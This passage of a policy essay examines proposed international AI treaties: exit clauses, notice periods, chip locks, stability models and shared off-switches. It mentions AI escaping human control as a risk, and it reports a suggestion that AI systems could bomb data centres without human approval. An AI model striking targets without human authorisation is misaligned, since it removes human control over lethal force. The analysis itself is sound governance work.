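Overlap also causes problems. Companies fill in similar reports for different bodies, and a small country may have too few specialists to attend every meeting. Kenya is the only African member of the network. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them, which is known as forum shopping. The United States voted against the UN panel but stayed in the smaller network it had founded, while China prefers the UN and its own organisation, WAICO. Companies can do something similar by presenting a certificate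 for good management when asked about dangerous abilities.

A single body could give companies one set of duties and employ enough specialists to check compliance. But a hostile government could then obstruct everything in one place, and the other members might have to build a substitute, as they did for WTO appeals. With several AI bodies already operating, governments could move part of the work to another one.

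The example of the internet supports Kerry and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates a single worldwide system of names and numbers, which continued after the US government gave up its formal role in overseeing it in 2016. This central system held together because nobody gains from using different addresses from everyone else, and the internet's many routes had little to do with it.

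Many overlapping bodies therefore seem a reasonable way to organise research, measurement and reporting, where members want one another's results, but they are a poor way to enforce a limit on dangerous models, because a developer can proceed if just one important government allows it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes developing the institutes' network alongside a stronger international agency, and likens the institutes' evaluations to the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. But IAEA inspectors have rights under agreements that bind states, while CAISI relies mostly on voluntary agreements with companies, and the network has no right to inspect anyone.

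## Proposed AI treaties that would make leaving slow or ineffective

Some researchers have drafted AI treaties that would give inspectors rights like those of IAEA inspectors. They worry most about weakest-link risks, where one departing state could endanger everyone, so they pay close attention to the exit clause. None of these treaties is in force.

### A ban with a costly exit

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most severe draft discussed here. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might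 take decades.

Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. This limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the limit to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods from an approved list. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms.

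To make the limits enforceable, each member would have to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. The rule would apply to any "covered chip cluster", defined as one more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. It would sit under an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China and would decide by consensus.

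A member could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to move all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to Council-approved places outside its territory, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would supervise this. After it left, any member with credible evidence that the former member was trying to build superintelligence could act against it, normally with sanctions first and with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

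A country that obeyed this clause when it left would gain little by leaving, because it would no longer have the chips to race with. But the United States would have to give up the most, since it has most of the world's AI chips, and its departure would do the most damage. A president who left the agreement to speed up American AI would be very unlikely to export or destroy those chips.

The Council would also struggle to enforce the exit clause. The United States would presumably keep its seat during the notice period, so it could veto the storage sites and any surprise inspection of its own territory, since both need consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and their proposal lets a member take protective action without the Council's approval. The exit clause therefore depends on whether China would act alone against the United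 States, or the United States against China.

### A shorter notice period

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a similar cap on training, while a few weaker countries have stayed out. He looks for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provided for a dissatisfied state to leave. Parties to the Paris Agreement, for example, could not give notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for three years.

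A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed, and developers can spend the last months preparing to race. Expert judgement would be more accurate, but governments may not accept the experts' view of which risks matter most. Finke recommends combining the two in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members still couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

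This makes reversal easy after the five years end, because a government that turned against the agreement would only have to reject every condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests the treaty could instead name a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough, but the United States would surely insist on being one of them.

Before then, a member could leave because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a case in which an outside country obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. According to Epoch AI's data, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site, one of the largest kind, would take 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the treaty by the time the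 data centre was ready, even if the outside country matched the record.

Finke's notice period is only four months so that a member can respond quickly to an outsider, while the one-year period in the draft by Scher and colleagues protects the members that stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the usual argument for long notice, that it prevents sudden opportunism. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke would drop the right to leave altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

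His example doesn't fully justify a fast exit for each member, because an outsider that caught up would threaten all of them, and they could respond by raising the cap together. A quick individual exit is more useful when the other members refuse to raise the cap, but it is equally useful to a government that wants to race.

### What each notice period would allow

Finke puts the American lead over China at seven months. The table assumes that one of the two countries gives notice that it will leave, the other keeps to the cap, and the country that leaves then progresses at its previous pace. It shows how many months after the notice the United States would begin to extend its lead if it left, or China would catch up if it left and the United States made no further progress.

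| The leaver's data centres | US leaves, 4 months' notice | China leaves, 4 months' notice | US leaves, 12 months' notice | China leaves, 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps them | 4 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
| It must build new ones afterwards, in 4 months | 8 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| It must build new ones afterwards, in 12 months | 16 | 23 | 24 | 31 |

With four months' notice, the other members would have time to negotiate, but could finish a data centre only by matching the record for the fastest build. With 12 months, they could complete a gigawatt site or pass new laws. Making the departing country give up its chips adds another four to 12 months, so it can delay that country as much as the notice period does. The delay would be longer if the country had also lost its chip-making equipment and had to find new chips.

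A longer notice period doesn't help the other members catch up, however, if they must also wait that long before leaving. Suppose the United States gives notice and China takes three months to decide to follow. China will leave three months after the United States, whether the notice period is four months or 12, and the American lead will have grown from seven months to about ten. A treaty could prevent this by letting every other member leave on the same day as the first. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a stronger version of this rule, under which one country's notice ended the treaty for all.

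In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after one year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a notice period that is long enough when governments sign a treaty may be too short two years later.

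### Chips that need permission

Members could also build the limits into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, describe AI chips with a secure processor that controls or records what the chip does. In one kind of agreement, the processor would only provide proof of how a country was using its chips, and other governments would retaliate if the country broke the rules. In the other, the chips would block forbidden work. All the governments in charge would have to digitally sign any change to the chips' rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip that hadn't received a new set would lock itself.

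The second kind gives more protection against an open reversal. A new president could revoke an order or ignore a treaty but could not unlock the country's chips without the other governments' signatures. The president could have new chips made without the locks, but that would take time, during which the other governments could respond.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rival powers would keep such an agreement. They set the value of staying in it at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, d the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first country to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither country gains by breaking the agreement if

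W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below about 74%. If winning is worth 2, p must be below about 56%. The model somewhat overstates stability, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe.

An election can change these numbers suddenly. Suppose a new government thinks the risk of catastrophe is only 1% and that winning is worth 2.5. It would break the agreement if it had more than about a 40% chance of winning, even with proof that its rival was complying.

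Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that agreements based on verification would usually be more stable. If one country cheats, others that notice quickly can resume their own work at once, which keeps p near 50%. If the rules are built into the chips and one country secretly finds a way round them, its rivals' chips remain locked while it races ahead. The exception is when a few hours of cheating could bring victory or disaster before anyone responded. Verification would then be too slow, and all the members would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible in 2025.

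### A pause that makes the next race faster

A later proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A, could make such a sudden race more likely. In this scenario, which AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They would restrict software progress but keep building data centres. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's new computing power. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to make this possible: giving each country off-switches for the other's computing power, and putting data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

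Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the extra chips would make a failed deal much more dangerous. By its reading of the plan, computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2033, and every tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks. By 2040 it might take less than a day, too fast for a government that needed several days to detect cheating. Forethought would rather stop the growth in chips first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it hard to destroy expensive ones already built.

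### Whether anyone would enforce the exit rule

Any of these agreements could fail if a government broke the exit rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. They chose what they call minimal deterrence, and mention mutual off-switches, chip licences and data centres in third countries as stronger options. They think leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use force against it. But a country might reverse course because a new leader did not share that view.

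The country that has to respond might also change its mind. Forethought points out that if the United States broke Plan A, China would have to choose between racing and a response in which both countries would lose their data centres. The economic damage would be certain and immediate. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may fade. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would contradict the understanding Bessent described in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human.

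Secret cheating may be easier to deter than open defiance. In Gan's example, a government gets a payoff of 2.5 by complying, 3.2 by cheating successfully, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and resumes the race. A 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. But as chips accumulate, the rival has less time to respond, so both countries must pay for closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months, still well short of Finke's five years.

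Chip supply is concentrated in a few countries, which makes enforcement easier at first. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a country that left would struggle to replace its locked ones. However, the agreement would depend on those few suppliers. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT. If the United States left and persuaded Taiwan and the makers of chip equipment to help it get unrestricted chips, the locks would matter less each year.

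Better algorithms would weaken a cap on computing power even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at their cap would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computing today. They therefore want to restrict research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The technical body could also lower the cap. Still, it is much harder to tell what researchers are thinking about than to count chips, and a country that left would keep its researchers.

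### The dangers of a shared off-switch

If chips need regular approval from every government in charge, a single government can shut down AI everywhere by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly disabled this requirement on its own chips could refuse in order to cripple its rivals. A government that had turned against the agreement could also, without cheating, demand concessions from the others before renewing its approval.

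Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some of the governments extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones. This works poorly with only two governments, because a majority would require both. If one signature is enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were using, and the devices that issue signatures could be designed not to sign two conflicting versions. But a government could move some chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them.

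Another remedy is to have chips fall back to a basic set of permissions instead of locking completely. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while governments argued, but nobody could train a new one. Aarne and Petrie say this would be very difficult to build into early versions. Rival powers might also suspect each other of hiding a flaw in the design. To guard against this, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would work only when both processors authorized it.

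Governments are far from accepting such controls. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and repeated this in the version published in July 2026. They suggest starting with smaller steps, including secure communication between senior American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles this step. At the same stage of the plan, each country would also warn the other before its largest training runs and confidentially disclose the locations of its data centres. Neither government has publicly agreed to either measure.
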